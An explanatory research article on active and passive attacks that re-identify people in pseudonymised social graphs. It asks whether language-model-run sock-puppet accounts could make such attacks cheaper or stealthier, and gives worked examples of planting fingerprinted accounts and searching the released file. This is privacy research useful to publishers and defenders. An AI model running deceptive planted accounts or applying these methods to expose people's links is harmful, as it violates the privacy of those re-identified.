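# Can accounts run by language models make it cheaper and stealthier to de-anonymise published social graphs?

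## What does publishing an anonymised social graph involve, and who can obtain one today?

A social graph is a record of a network's users and the links between them. Researchers call each user a node and each link an edge. A link can be a friendship that both people confirmed, a one-way "follow", a phone call or an e-mail. Epidemiologists use social graphs to study how infections spread, sociologists to study friendship, and computer scientists to test methods for finding communities in large networks.

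Hardly any of this work needs names. The publisher is the body that prepares a graph for release (some papers say "curator" or "data owner"), and it usually replaces each name with a random label and keeps the links. This produces a pseudonymised graph, which most papers call "anonymised". That word is too strong, because each person still has their own node, with all their links. Re-identification means working out which named person a label stands for.

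A small example is a members-only forum with six users. Anna is linked to Ben, Carla, Dev and Elif. Ben and Carla are also linked to each other, and Elif is linked to Farid. The graph has six nodes, which are the users, and six edges, which are the links between them. The publisher replaces each name with a number, such as 417 for Anna and 902 for Ben, and puts the list of relabelled links online.

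Anna downloads it. She remembers having four contacts on the forum, and only 417 has four links, so 417 is her. One of her four neighbours has no other link, and Dev once told her that she was his only contact there. Another has a link to somebody outside Anna's circle, which fits Elif, who Anna knows is in touch with Farid. The remaining two must be Ben and Carla, and the file contains a link between them that neither had ever mentioned to her. This is a passive attack, which means re-identification by someone who uses only existing knowledge and alters nothing in the network.

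An outsider who knows none of the six has to prepare. Before the publisher copies the data, the outsider opens a few fake accounts on the forum, links them to one another in an unusual pattern, and links them to Ben and Carla as well. The pattern is then in the published file, and whoever planted it can look for it and follow its outward links to Ben and Carla. This is an active attack, meaning re-identification by someone who altered the network before its release, and each fake account is a planted account. (The security literature says "Sybil", everyday speech "sock puppet".)

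*Wherefore Art Thou R3579X?* (Backstrom, Dwork and Kleinberg, 2007) introduced both attacks. It borrowed the words "active" and "passive" from codebreaking, where some attackers only read messages and others tamper with them to make them easier to decipher. The paper also describes the hope behind removing names, which is that a graph with random labels will be like the complete social network of Mars. Nobody on Earth learns anything from one Martian being called "Groark" and another "Zoark". But the attacker knows some of the people in the data, and may well be a user of the network whose graph is published.

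### What the attacker learns, and whom it hurts

Backstrom and colleagues chose to study graphs that show only who is linked to whom, without times, text or profiles. An attacker who has located several named people in such a graph learns which of them are linked to each other and how many links each person has.

Re-identifying someone in a published social graph often gains an attacker nothing. *De-anonymizing Social Networks* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2009) notes that most online social networks show links publicly by default and that few users change the setting. If the graph records public follows, the attacker gets a list that was already on the person's profile page.

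Backstrom and colleagues singled out e-mail, messaging and closed communities as places where users strongly expect privacy. A single link there may connect an employee to a journalist, or a member of a patients' forum to somebody who has told no one about the illness. Phone records can be similarly revealing. Narayanan and Shmatikov mention the investigation of Tim Donaghy, a disgraced basketball referee, in which the pattern of his calls served as evidence. They also cite a graph of sexual relationships among almost 1,000 students at an unnamed high school in the American Midwest. Researchers collected it for Add Health, a survey of adolescent health, and published it in pseudonymised form. The graph shows how many partners each student had, and if the file also gives each student's gender, one link can reveal a student's sexual orientation.

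That example also shows how the harm grows when the publisher releases more than links. If an age, a department or a list of interests appears beside a label, anyone who can work out whose label it is learns these too. Narayanan and Shmatikov considered such attributes usually far more sensitive than the links, but thought it hardly sensitive to learn merely that someone belongs to a network. Their view of membership is fair for a network that half the country uses, but it seems wrong for a closed forum about addiction or a banned political movement, where membership is what people need to keep secret.

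### Scripted accounts and model-run accounts

A planted account that real users and the platform's staff can see has to pass for a person. A scripted account does this by following fixed rules or templates. It might post from a prepared list, follow new people at set intervals, and answer every message with one of a few stock replies. A large language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce a fitting continuation or answer, even to text that was not in its training data. A language-model agent combines such a model with software that lets it act. The software gives the model the contents of a page, the model outputs the next action (write a reply, accept a request, do nothing), and the software carries it out and returns the result, after which the cycle repeats. A model-run account is a planted account whose posts, replies and actions come from this cycle. Unlike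 a scripted account, it can tailor its replies to what the other person has just written, including on subjects its operator never thought of. Whether this makes real people more willing to link to it, or platforms less able to catch it, has to be measured.

### Which graphs anyone can download

An active attack works only if the planted accounts are in the network when the publisher copies it and the attacker can later obtain the file, or at least search it. People who discuss the attack tend to assume that the attacker will get this access, which was reasonable in 2009. Narayanan and Shmatikov surveyed the data sharing of the time and found published research on the mobile-phone call graphs of 7 million, 3 million and 2.5 million customers, and on the landline calls of 2.1 million Hungarians. AT&T had its own researchers, but smaller phone companies had to give their graphs to outsiders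 if they wanted them studied. Social networks often gave advertisers their entire graph with the names removed.

Getting data from the big platforms has since become much harder. Twitter, now X, withdrew its free programming interface for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool, in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*).

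The older files are still available from SNAP, a collection of network data that Jure Leskovec and Andrej Krevl assembled at Stanford University. They include graphs of LiveJournal (4.8 million users), Pokec (1.6 million) and Friendster (65.6 million users and 1.8 billion links). Some of SNAP's smaller files come closer to the private settings that worried Backstrom and colleagues. One records messages among 1,899 users of a Facebook-like platform at the University of California, Irvine. Another, described on SNAP's *email Eu core* page, covers 1,005 people at a large European research institution. It links two people if one sent the other at least one e-mail, and it assigns each person to one of 42 departments. SNAP explains its anonymisation most clearly for a set of Facebook friendships that volunteers contributed through an app. According to its *Social circles* page, the group replaced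 Facebook's internal user numbers with new values and hid the meaning of the profile fields, so that "political=Democratic Party" would become "political=anonymized feature 1".

These files are no use to someone planning an active attack now, because they are snapshots that cannot include accounts created after they were taken. Many are well over a decade old (the Slashdot graphs date from 2008 and 2009). People who know something about the users can still try passive attacks on the old files. Accounts planted now, whether scripts or models run them, threaten only future releases.

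*A Blue Start* (Smith, Amburg and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the new releases, which covers nearly the whole of Bluesky, a network that resembles Twitter. It contains 39.7 million accounts, 2.4 billion follows and about 366,000 "starter packs", which are lists of accounts that users recommend to newcomers. The current version holds records up to 18 October 2025. The publishers replaced every account's permanent identifier with an integer, deleted the names and descriptions of the starter packs, and reduced all times to the day. The Social Media Archive (SOMAR) hosts the file under a licence that allows free reuse but requires users to agree not to re-identify anyone. SOMAR's parent organisation, ICPSR, describes that kind of licence as typical of SOMAR's public tier, which requires only a free account and acceptance of the terms (*What is the difference between SOMAR Public Data,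 Controlled Download Data*). Anyone who opens an account and agrees to the terms can therefore probably obtain this graph.

The file dates every follow, which would make an active attack easier, because the attacker knows when the planted accounts followed whom and could use those dates to search for them. Backstrom and colleagues made their attack work without timing information, but remarked that its absence made the task harder. However, Smith and colleagues fetched the follow lists of active accounts only. Bluesky's moderators had taken down 1.81 million accounts by the time of the collection, and these still appear in the list of users, but the follows they made are missing. A planted account must therefore still be active when the data is collected, or the file will not include its links to its targets.

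Bluesky runs on an open protocol, so anyone can ask its servers who follows whom, with names and without an account. Smith and colleagues concede that a determined person could re-identify every user in their file, but argue that this would take about as much effort as collecting the data again. This seems right, and it makes planted accounts pointless here. *Finding Common Ground* (2026), a later study of the starter packs, describes a network of 2 million accounts and 846 million follows in which each user appears under their permanent public identifier. De-anonymising the file could still expose links that have since disappeared. Someone who unfollowed an account last month might prefer that the old link stay forgotten, but a dated snapshot preserves it.

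X's terms forbid researchers to pass on raw data. *Friends as Sensors* (2026), a study of misinformation that used data from X, published files on engagement and timing with all text, profile and link fields removed. It replaced the identifiers with salted one-way hashes, which are strings computed from the original identifier and some added random data in a way that nobody can practically reverse. Such a hash hides a name well but does not hide a pattern of links, if the file contains one.

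### Which graphs require a contract

Where links are not public, publishers now mostly give researchers access under conditions. SOMAR has two stricter tiers above the public one. For the middle tier, researchers submit a short application and, once approved, download the data to their own computers. For the strictest, ICPSR requires a signed agreement and an ethics review, and the data never leave a "virtual data enclave", a remote computer on which researchers work under the archive's rules. Similarly, researchers can use the programming interface of Meta's Content Library only inside Meta's own secure environment or SOMAR's enclave, according to ICPSR's *SOMAR Newsletter* (2026).

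Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act is the route most likely to open up private graphs. It obliges platforms with more than 45 million users in the Union to give researchers data for studying systemic risks. Ireland's regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, describes two procedures in its *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025). For publicly accessible data, researchers apply directly to the platform. A March 2026 post on Snurblog, the blog of the media scholar Axel Bruns, reported that X rejected about three quarters of these applications, while TikTok approved about three quarters. For data that are not public, a national regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator must vet the researcher before sending the platform a formal request.

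The vetted route matters here because the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025), which contains the detailed rules, lists "relationship networks" among the data that researchers may request. An applicant must show affiliation to a research organisation and independence from commercial interests, disclose the funding, commit to publishing the results free of charge, and explain why the project needs these data and how it will protect them. The coordinator then decides the form of access, which can be a transfer of the data to the researchers or a secure processing environment. The operator of such an environment must give each researcher an individual login and keep logs of what each one did.

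The rules took effect on 29 October 2025 (Agence Europe, *DSA*, 2025), but very little data has been released under them so far. One team that applied for TikTok data on the day the application portal opened waited until 19 February 2026 for an answer and failed on five of seven criteria, according to its members' account in the DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026). By 19 May, the coordinators had received 49 applications, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). An official told Brandstätter that no researcher had yet obtained access (*First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, 2026). By mid-September, the coordinators had still not approved any application for non-public data, according to Bruns's notes on a keynote by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS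 (*Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*, 2026).

Vetting and secure environments are a serious obstacle for an attacker. To obtain a vetted release, someone who had planted accounts on a platform would have to become a credible researcher, recruit or deceive one, or steal the data from one. Searching for the planted accounts inside a secure environment would also leave a trace in the logs. Commercial sharing is harder to judge from outside. Bruns notes that the platforms which call their data too sensitive for researchers regularly sell it to customers, but does not say in what form, or whether the sales include links between users.

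The graphs that anyone can download today are thus mostly old or already public, and new private ones are available only under contract. This is an inference from the access rules and a handful of collections, since nobody seems to have counted releases worldwide. The clearest remaining target for de-anonymisation is a future open release of a private network, like the e-mail and campus-message files hosted by Stanford.

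### Two questions and a baseline

Language models could make an attack cheaper without making it stealthier, or the reverse. An attack becomes cheaper if the attacker spends less money, labour or time for each person re-identified. It becomes stealthier if the platform or the publisher notices fewer of the planted accounts. The platform may remove these accounts before the release, and the publisher may find them in the graph and delete them. A model might help the attacker evade one but not the other. Fluent replies don't disguise an odd arrangement of links unless they also persuade real users to add links of their own.

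The baseline for both cost and stealth is the same attack with scripted accounts, on the same network and against the same targets. There appears to be no published experiment in which model-run accounts carry out the attack, so the comparison has to combine separate evidence about the attack and about the accounts. Narayanan and Shmatikov explained in 2009 why they expected the attack to fail on a large scale. Platforms check e-mail addresses and other details, which makes it laborious to open many accounts. Real users also have little reason to accept a link from a planted account or return one. A cluster of accounts that link to one another and to many outsiders, but get no links back from those outsiders, is conspicuous, even though accounts without followers are common (13.6 million of the 36.4 million accounts in the Bluesky graph of Smith and colleagues have none). And many networks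 disclose a link only when it is mutual. On those networks, a planted account that no target accepts has no link to any target in the published file, so finding that account doesn't help the attacker identify the targets.

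## How do a few planted accounts identify people in the published graph?

Backstrom and colleagues imagined an attacker who picks some users by name and wants to know which pairs of them are linked. They designed the attack for networks in which one person can create a link alone. If links represent messages, for example, a planted account only has to message its target. They also assumed that the publisher removes the direction of each link, so the published graph shows that two people were in contact but not who wrote to whom. Such an undirected graph is harder to attack, because directions would give the attacker extra information.

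### A search by hand

Suppose an outsider wants to know whether Ben and Carla, from the six-person forum described earlier, are in contact. Before the release, the outsider opens three accounts and links them in a chain, X1 to X2 to X3. The outsider then tosses a coin to decide whether to link X1 and X3 too, gets heads, and adds the link. Then X1 writes to Ben, and both X1 and X2 write to Carla.

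A target's fingerprint is the set of planted accounts linked to that target. Ben's fingerprint is {X1} and Carla's is {X1, X2}. The outsider also notes that X1 has four links, X2 has three and X3 has two. The publisher then replaces the nine names with numbers and releases the following file.

| Label | Linked to | Number of links |
|---|---|---|
| 118 | 417 | 1 |
| 233 | 417, 506, 781, 902 | 4 |
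| 340 | 655 | 1 |
| 417 | 118, 233, 655, 902 | 4 |
| 506 | 233, 781, 864 | 3 |
| 655 | 340, 417 | 2 |
| 781 | 233, 506, 864, 902 | 4 |
| 864 | 506, 781 | 2 |
| 902 | 233, 417, 781 | 3 |

X1 has four links, so it must be 233, 417 or 781. X2 has three links. The only neighbour of 417 with three links is 902, but 902 has no neighbour with two links that could be X3, so X1 is not 417. From 233, X2 could be 902, which fails for the same reason, or 506. Label 506 has a neighbour with two links, 864, but X3 is linked to X1 and 864 is not linked to 233, so X1 is not 233 either. The only remaining candidate is 781. It is linked to 506, which is linked to 864, and 864 has two links, one of them to 781. X1, X2 and X3 are therefore 781, 506 and 864.

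Among the other six labels, only 902 is linked to 781 but to neither of the other planted accounts, so 902 is Ben. Only 233 is linked to both 781 and 506, so 233 is Carla. The row for 902 contains 233, so Ben and Carla are in contact. By subtracting the planted links, the outsider can also see that each has two real contacts, the other and 417. Label 417 is Anna, but she has no fingerprint, so the outsider learns only that Ben and Carla both know somebody with four links.

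Three accounts could have marked more than two people. *Robust active attacks on social graphs* (Mauw, Ramírez-Cruz and Trujillo-Rasua, 2018) lists the seven fingerprints that three accounts allow: three with one account each, three with two, and one with all three. The empty set is useless because a target with no link to a planted account can't be distinguished from other users who have none. In general, k accounts allow 2ᵏ − 1 fingerprints, so each additional account roughly doubles the number.

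### The walk-based attack

On a network with millions of users, the attacker may face three problems that did not arise on the forum. Another group of users may happen to have the same pattern of links, leaving the attacker unable to tell which group is the planted one. The pattern may also be symmetrical, so that the attacker finds the right group but cannot tell its members apart. (X1, X2 and X3 all had links to one another, so only their different numbers of links distinguished them.) Finally, the search may take too long. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2015), in *Graph Watermarks*, point out that finding a given small pattern in a large graph is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast on every graph.

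Backstrom and colleagues described two versions of the active attack. The more practical one is the walk-based attack, a larger version of the forum example. The attacker opens k accounts, puts them in a fixed order, and randomly chooses how many real users each will link to. The attacker then assigns each target a different set of accounts, called its fingerprint, and links those accounts to the target. Fingerprints of at most three accounts are enough for the proof. Accounts that still need links then link to other users, provided that no other user ends up with a target's fingerprint. Finally, the attacker links each account to the next one in the order, forming a chain, and tosses a coin to decide whether to link each remaining pair of accounts.

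The coin tosses make a double unlikely and, in a large pattern, make symmetry unlikely too. A small pattern is often symmetrical in some way, and the attacker then has to tell the accounts apart by their numbers of links, as on the forum. The chain saves the attacker from having to consider every possible group of k labels. A program can instead start at each label that has as many links as the first account and walk from neighbour to neighbour. At each step, it checks whether the new label has the right number of links (the degree test) and whether it is linked to exactly the right earlier labels on the path (the internal structure test). The program drops a path as soon as it fails either test. If only one path reaches length k, its labels are the planted accounts in the right order.

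The internal structure test keeps the search from branching out of control, even though each label may have dozens of neighbours to try. The eighth account, for example, has seven predecessors. The chain fixes its link to one of them, and coin tosses decided whether it links to each of the other six, so a wrong label passes all six comparisons with a probability of 1 in 64. If no account has more than 60 links, each path therefore has on average less than one wrong continuation from the eighth account on, and this average falls with every further account. Backstrom and colleagues proved that the total number of steps grows hardly faster than the number of users.

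The attacker must not only find the planted accounts but also know which is which. In *On the (k,ℓ)-multiset anonymity measure for social graphs*, Estrada-Moreno, Fernández and colleagues (2025) argue that it is a strong assumption that an attacker will recover the accounts in the correct order, at least once the publisher has altered some links. If the attacker has found seven accounts but cannot tell them apart, Ben's link to X1 looks the same as somebody else's link to X5. The attacker can then distinguish fingerprints only by their size, which reduces the number of distinguishable fingerprints from 127 to seven.

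### How many accounts guarantee a unique pattern

An attacker needs about 2 log₂ n accounts in a network of n users. Backstrom and colleagues proved that k = (2 + δ) log₂ n accounts are enough for any δ > 0. With that many accounts, the probability that the graph contains another copy of the planted subgraph approaches zero as n grows. The theorem holds for every network and every choice of targets.

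The core of the proof adapts an argument from the 1940s by the mathematician Paul Erdős. It bounds the probability that some k real users, taken in some order, have the same pattern of links as the planted accounts. Any k users may happen to form a chain, so the proof assumes that the k − 1 links of the chain match. Each of the other m = (k − 1)(k − 2)/2 pairs has to agree with a coin toss, with a link for heads and no link for tails, so the k users match with a probability of at most 1 in 2ᵐ. There are fewer than nᵏ ways to choose k users in order. By the union bound, the probability that at least one choice matches is no greater than the sum of the separate probabilities, so it is less than nᵏ/2ᵐ.

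LiveJournal, the blogging site on which they tested the attack, had 4.4 million users in their data. For that n, 2 log₂ n is about 44, but with 44 accounts the bound is far above 1, so it doesn't limit the probability. With 47 accounts the bound is still about 4.7, but with 48 it drops below one in three million. The drop is so steep because the 48th account multiplies the number of choices by 4.4 million but adds 46 coin tosses, which have about 70 trillion possible outcomes. By this simple calculation, an attacker needs 48 accounts for a network of LiveJournal's size.

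This argument covers only doubles that consist entirely of real users. A double might also combine most of the planted accounts with a few real people, and most of the full proof is devoted to ruling that out. A real user who replaced just one planted account would need the same links to the other 47 as that account has. Coin tosses decided at least 45 of those links, so the probability of a match is at most one in 35 trillion for each candidate. With only 4.4 million candidates, even one match is improbable.

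The attacker needs only about two more accounts each time the number of users doubles. Zhao and colleagues used the same theorem to help publishers trace leaked graphs. Their method hides a different random pattern in each copy of a graph, so the publisher can tell whose copy leaked. The patterns need 52 nodes for a LiveJournal graph with 5.2 million users, and fewer than 100 for the whole of Facebook, which had around a billion users at the time.

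### Seven accounts on LiveJournal

Forty-eight accounts is a worst-case figure. Backstrom and colleagues simulated the attack on a February 2006 copy of LiveJournal's friendship network, which contained 77 million links, to see how many accounts it needs on a real network. They removed the user names, added the planted accounts to their copy and ran the search. All the data came from users who had made their blogs public, and the researchers did not attack the live site or open accounts on it. Links on LiveJournal have a direction, which the researchers dropped because the attack is harder without it.

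Seven planted accounts were enough for the attack to succeed at a high rate. It identified 34 targets on average when each account had between 10 and 20 links to real users, and 70 when each had between 20 and 60. Seventy people form 2,415 pairs, and the attacker can see whether each pair is linked. Both ranges are normal for LiveJournal users, so the accounts would not have drawn attention by having unusually many links.

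Seven accounts allow 127 fingerprints, but the attack stopped at 70 targets because the number of links was limited. Each account belongs to 64 of the 127 fingerprints, so using all of them would take 64 links per account. The researchers had capped the number at 60, and most accounts had drawn a lower number. An attacker who wants more targets can open an eighth account or have the seven make more contacts, but both make the accounts easier to notice.

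Seven accounts could replace 48 only because the number of links each account had made the planted subgraph unique. The pattern of links among the seven accounts, which depended on just 15 coin tosses, was not enough. Backstrom and colleagues counted 734 possible patterns of seven nodes with a path through all of them, and found every one already present among LiveJournal's real users. (They call the patterns "Hamiltonian", which often implies a closed loop, but 734 matches the count for open paths in *Number of simple traceable graphs on n nodes*, an entry in the OEIS, an online encyclopedia of number sequences.)

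These numbers carry far more information than the coin tosses. Fifteen tosses have 32,768 possible outcomes, while seven numbers between 10 and 20 have about 19 million possible combinations, and seven between 20 and 60 have about 195 billion. The proof doesn't use this information because it has to hold even where the degree test doesn't help.

Using fewer accounts makes the attack more fragile, however. The proof needs only the links among the planted accounts, which the attacker controls completely, so a subgraph of 48 accounts remains unique even if strangers link to it without the attacker's knowledge. An attack with seven accounts depends on the degree test, so a single unexpected link to one of them makes the exact search fail. An attacker can usually see who has linked to an account, but may not know which day the publisher copied the network. Mauw and colleagues later developed a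 search that tolerates such small differences, mainly to cope with publishers who alter links on purpose.

The search was fast. When each planted account had 10 to 20 links, about 70,000 LiveJournal users had the same number of links as the first planted account. The whole search took about 90,000 steps, so nearly every wrong path ended at its first or second user.

The simulation shows that an attacker can find the planted accounts and follow their links once both are in the published graph. It assumed that no moderator would remove an account before the release and that no target would have to approve a contact. Critics of the attack soon focused on whether these assumptions were realistic for the networks of the time.

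### The cut-based attack

Backstrom and colleagues showed that an attack guaranteed to work on every network of n accounts, whoever the targets are, needs at least on the order of √(log n) planted accounts. Roughly, this is because a small number of accounts can form only a limited number of patterns, and a large enough network can contain a copy of each. In a network that does, any pattern the attacker plants will already exist elsewhere.

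The second version, the cut-based attack, needs only about that many accounts. To identify b targets, the attacker opens 3b + 3 accounts and decides by coin toss whether to link each pair of them. Then b of the accounts each link to a different target. With three targets, there are 12 accounts, which have many links among themselves and only three to accounts outside the group.

Cutting three links is enough to separate the 12 planted accounts from everyone else, but splitting the group itself takes at least four cuts. The attacker uses this difference to find the accounts in the published graph. The attacker first computes a Gomory–Hu tree, which compactly records the minimum number of links that must be cut to separate each pair of nodes. The attacker then uses the tree to divide the graph into clusters whose members stay connected to one another when any three links are cut, selects the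 clusters with exactly 12 members, and compares each one with the planted pattern.

Fewer accounts are enough because far fewer groups have to be ruled out. The proof for the walk-based attack has to cover almost nᵏ selections of users, which may overlap in any way. The clusters do not overlap, so a network of 100 million users has at most 8.3 million clusters of 12. Each cluster can be matched to the pattern in 12! ways (about 479 million), and a false match requires all 66 pairs to agree with their coin tosses. By the union bound, the probability of a false match is below 6 in 100,000. The attacker also has to avoid patterns that are symmetrical or too loosely connected, which excludes about three quarters of random 12-node patterns. Backstrom and colleagues therefore let the attacker generate 100 patterns and choose a good one. Even if the probability of a false match is multiplied by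 100 to allow for this choice, the attack identifies the three targets with a probability of at least 99%. With 15 accounts, the same bound for a single pattern is about two in ten trillion.

This version is probably the worse choice for an actual attacker, because each target needs its own account plus two more to hold the group together. By the formula, 70 targets would take 213 accounts, while the walk-based attack reached 70 targets on LiveJournal with seven. The comparison is a little unfair, since the figure of 213 comes with a guarantee and the figure of seven comes from an experiment on a single network. Computing the Gomory–Hu tree of a large graph is also much slower than walking along chains.

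The publisher can also look for the planted accounts by computing the same clusters as the attacker and inspecting every small one that has hardly any links to the rest of the network. It does not need to know the secret pattern, because a dense group of 12 people with only three outside contacts in total is rare in most networks. This method would not single out the accounts in the walk-based attack, because each has dozens of links to ordinary users.

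### Can the publisher see the pattern?

Backstrom and colleagues thought that a publisher would find it very hard to recognise the planted accounts in the walk-based version. The publisher does not know which planted accounts are linked to each other or how many links each account should have, so it cannot run the attacker's search. It would have to notice something unusual about the group, and seven nodes among 4.4 million are too few for most statistical oddities to be significant.

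The researchers also found little that was unusual about the planted group. Every possible pattern of links among its seven accounts also occurs among real users. To compare density, the researchers took LiveJournal users with at least seven links and grouped each of them with their six best-connected neighbours. More than 90% of these groups had at least 11 of the 21 possible links. A planted group has six links from its chain, and a coin toss decides each of the other 15, so it reaches 11 links about 94% of the time. By this measure the two kinds of group are practically the same. Nearly all the real groups were also about as well connected to the rest of the network as the planted group.

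The attacker's steps before the release look equally ordinary. Legitimate users also open accounts and write to people, though the network's terms of service may forbid doing so for the attacker's purpose. Several attackers can plant accounts in the same network at once without interfering with each other, so a publisher that finds and deletes one group cannot be sure that it was the only one.

These are all ways in which the accounts do not stand out, but Backstrom and colleagues did not build a detector and try it on planted accounts. They acknowledged that detectability is hard to capture formally. Later authors have mostly agreed that such accounts are hard to detect. Estrada-Moreno and colleagues write that defenders cannot reliably detect the attacker's nodes. Mauw and colleagues add that many defences against fake accounts only try to keep their number below about log n, so a small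 group is likely to get through.

Zhao and colleagues were less confident about new nodes. Like the attacker, they needed patterns that the recipient of a graph could not find and remove. They decided against adding each pattern as a set of new nodes, because outsiders would find it too easily and because it is very difficult to choose connecting links that look natural. Instead they rewired the links among existing users, which an attacker with planted accounts cannot do. But their patterns were much larger than seven nodes. In a pattern of 52, each node links to about 26 of the others, for a total of nearly 700 links. This suggests that an attacker who wanted the mathematical guarantee would have to plant a more visible pattern, and that the seven-account version is harder to spot mainly because it is small.

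The argument also depends on the graph being undirected. In the file that Backstrom and colleagues examined, a link from a planted account to a stranger looks the same as a mutual friendship. If the publisher keeps the directions, or checks its own records before removing them, it can see that all the links between the planted accounts and everybody else start from the planted accounts. Narayanan and Shmatikov examined a directed LiveJournal graph from late 2006 and found no group of seven users with a path through all of them and no incoming links from outside the group. (They attribute the seven-node chain to the cut-based attack, but it belongs to the walk-based one.) Planted accounts that nobody links back to would therefore stand out on that network.

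### Real friends in place of planted accounts

An attacker can also use real accounts whose contacts they already know. Anna found herself in the forum's file because she knew her own contacts, and a few friends who pool such knowledge can do the same in a much larger network. In the passive attack that Backstrom and colleagues tested, one user recruits some friends, and together they record their links to each other and their other contacts. After the release, they run much the same search as in the walk-based attack. The main difference is that the friends have not deliberately linked themselves in a chain, but the search can start from the recruiter, who has a link to each of the others.

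The friends can improve the search by counting, for each subset of the group, how many outsiders have links to exactly those members. They then reject any set of labels whose counts differ from their own. On the LiveJournal graph, a random user and their best-connected friends could usually find themselves with a group of five. When they used the counts, four people were enough, and often three were. Searching for a group of six took less than a tenth of a second on an ordinary desktop computer.

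Four friends who did not plan their links do better than seven accounts designed for the purpose, because the researchers limited the planted accounts to 60 links each to keep them inconspicuous. Many people have a friend with far more than 60 links, and few users have that many, so looking for one who does narrows the search a great deal. When the researchers considered only groups of friends whose members had as many links as the planted accounts, the two methods did about equally well.

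Once the friends have found themselves in the graph, they can identify an outsider only if that person has links to a combination of group members that no other outsider shares. On the forum, suppose that Anna, Ben and Carla work together. Dev and Elif are each linked only to Anna in the group, so this method cannot tell them apart. It cannot identify Farid either, because he has no link to the group. On LiveJournal, even groups of six typically identified only a small number of people, all of whom were already contacts of some member.

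The friends can choose their targets freely if they add a few links before the release, which Backstrom and colleagues called the semi-passive attack. They look for a combination of group members such that no outsider is linked to exactly those members, and then link those members to the target. For example, no outsider on the forum is linked to both Ben and Carla but not to Anna. If Ben and Carla each write to Farid, he becomes the only person with that fingerprint. The number of people a group can identify this way grows exponentially with its size and approaches what the active attack achieves with planted accounts.

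These attacks use no fake accounts that a platform could detect, and in the purely passive version the participants use the network normally until the graph is released. In the semi-passive version, real people with real histories on the network send a few unexpected messages. But an attacker must already be a member and have several friends there who are willing to take part. Outsiders, for whom planted accounts were invented, can't use either version unless they persuade members of the network to help.

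## Does altering the graph before publication stop the attack?

Besides removing names, a publisher can add or remove links before the release, which researchers call perturbation. Very little perturbation is enough to defeat the attack in its original form, because the search accepts only an exact match. In the forum example, suppose the publisher deletes the link between 781 and 864, two of the three planted accounts. The outsider is looking for a label with four links whose neighbours fit the plan, but 781 now has only three. The search tries 233 and 417, rejects both and ends with no candidate.

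An outsider who knew the labels of the planted accounts could still fail to identify people by their links to those accounts. Ben's fingerprint was {X1} and Carla's was {X1, X2}. If the publisher happens to delete the link between Carla and X2, both fingerprints become {X1}, and the planted links no longer distinguish the two people.

Several studies found that small changes like these stop the attack, and many researchers concluded that active attacks were a negligible threat. Mauw and colleagues disagreed, arguing that the attack's weakness was its requirement for an exact match, which an attacker can drop.

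### Matching the nearest fingerprint

Their robust attack begins by choosing fingerprints that are farther apart. The distance between two fingerprints is the number of planted accounts that appear in only one of them. Ben's {X1} and Carla's {X1, X2} are at distance 1, so one changed link can make them identical. If the outsider had given Ben {X1} and Carla {X2, X3}, the distance would have been 3, the largest possible with three accounts.

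Suppose the publisher's changes then turn Ben's fingerprint into {X1, X2} and Carla's into {X2}. Neither matches the plan exactly, but the nearest match is still the right one for both. Carla's planned fingerprint, {X2, X3}, is at distance 1 from {X2} and distance 2 from {X1, X2}. Ben's planned fingerprint, {X1}, is at distance 1 from {X1, X2} and distance 2 from {X2}.

Mauw and colleagues proved that this always works if the changes are small enough. Let δ be the smallest distance between any two planned fingerprints. If every target's fingerprint changes in fewer than δ/2 places, each planned fingerprint is closer than δ/2 to its own altered version and farther than δ/2 from everyone else's. To see why, suppose Carla's planned fingerprint were within δ/2 of Ben's altered one. Ben's altered fingerprint is less than δ/2 from his planned one, so the two planned fingerprints would be less than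 δ apart, which contradicts the definition of δ. Engineers use the same principle to correct errors in digital messages.

Tolerating changed links reduces the number of people the attacker can target. Three accounts allow seven fingerprints, but the attacker can use only four if each pair must be at distance 2 or more, and only two if the distance must be at least 3. Eight accounts allow 255 fingerprints. According to the standard tables for error-correcting codes, at most 20 of these can be at distance 3 or more from one another, the distance needed to correct for one changed link per target. Correcting for two changed links requires a distance of at least 5, which limits eight accounts to four targets.

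The attacker also has to find the planted accounts in a graph that no longer contains the exact pattern. The robust search scores every candidate group by counting the pairs that are linked in the plan but not in the group, or the reverse, and adding the differences in how many outsiders each account is linked to. It drops any group whose score exceeds a limit and keeps those with the lowest score. If several groups tie, the attacker picks one at random.

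Tied scores are a danger in small graphs. After the publisher deletes the link between 781 and 864, the true group on the forum has a score of 1, but so do the group 233, 506 and 781, which includes Carla, and the group 233, 781 and 902, which includes both targets. A looser search finds the planted accounts more often, but it also matches more groups of real users.

### Success on small graphs and the problem of scale

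Mauw and colleagues tested both attacks on random graphs of 200 users, with 10,000 graphs for each of 20 densities. They added eight planted accounts to each graph and then flipped 1%, 5% or 10% of all pairs of accounts, removing the link if a pair had one and adding a link if it had none. An attack counted as successful only if it identified every target. With 1% of pairs flipped, the original attack failed completely, while the robust attack succeeded with a probability of around 0.6. The researchers judged that the robust attack still did acceptably well at 5%. A later paper by the same group reports that large amounts of random noise stop it.

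A rough calculation shows why the two attacks differ so much. The 208 accounts form 21,528 pairs, so flipping 1% of them changes 215, of which about 16 involve a planted account. That almost always makes an exact search fail. But each target forms only eight pairs with the planted accounts, so about 92% of targets keep their fingerprints unchanged. The attacker's main difficulty is therefore finding the planted accounts.

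These percentages do not carry over to real social networks because they are percentages of all pairs of users, not of links. Flipping 1% of pairs is a mild change in a random graph where half of all pairs are linked, but in a large social network, where almost no pairs are linked, it ruins the data by adding far more false links than there are real ones.

| | Test graph with half of all pairs linked | LiveJournal |
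|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 208 | 4.4 million |
| Pairs of accounts | 21,528 | 9.7 trillion |
| Links | about 10,000 | 77 million |
| Flips at 1% of pairs | 215 | 97 billion |
| Flips per real link | 0.02 | about 1,260 |

At that rate, each LiveJournal user would gain about 44,000 false links. No one would publish or want to use such a file, so the test does not show how much noise could be added to a large network while keeping it useful, or how well the robust attack would work against that much noise.

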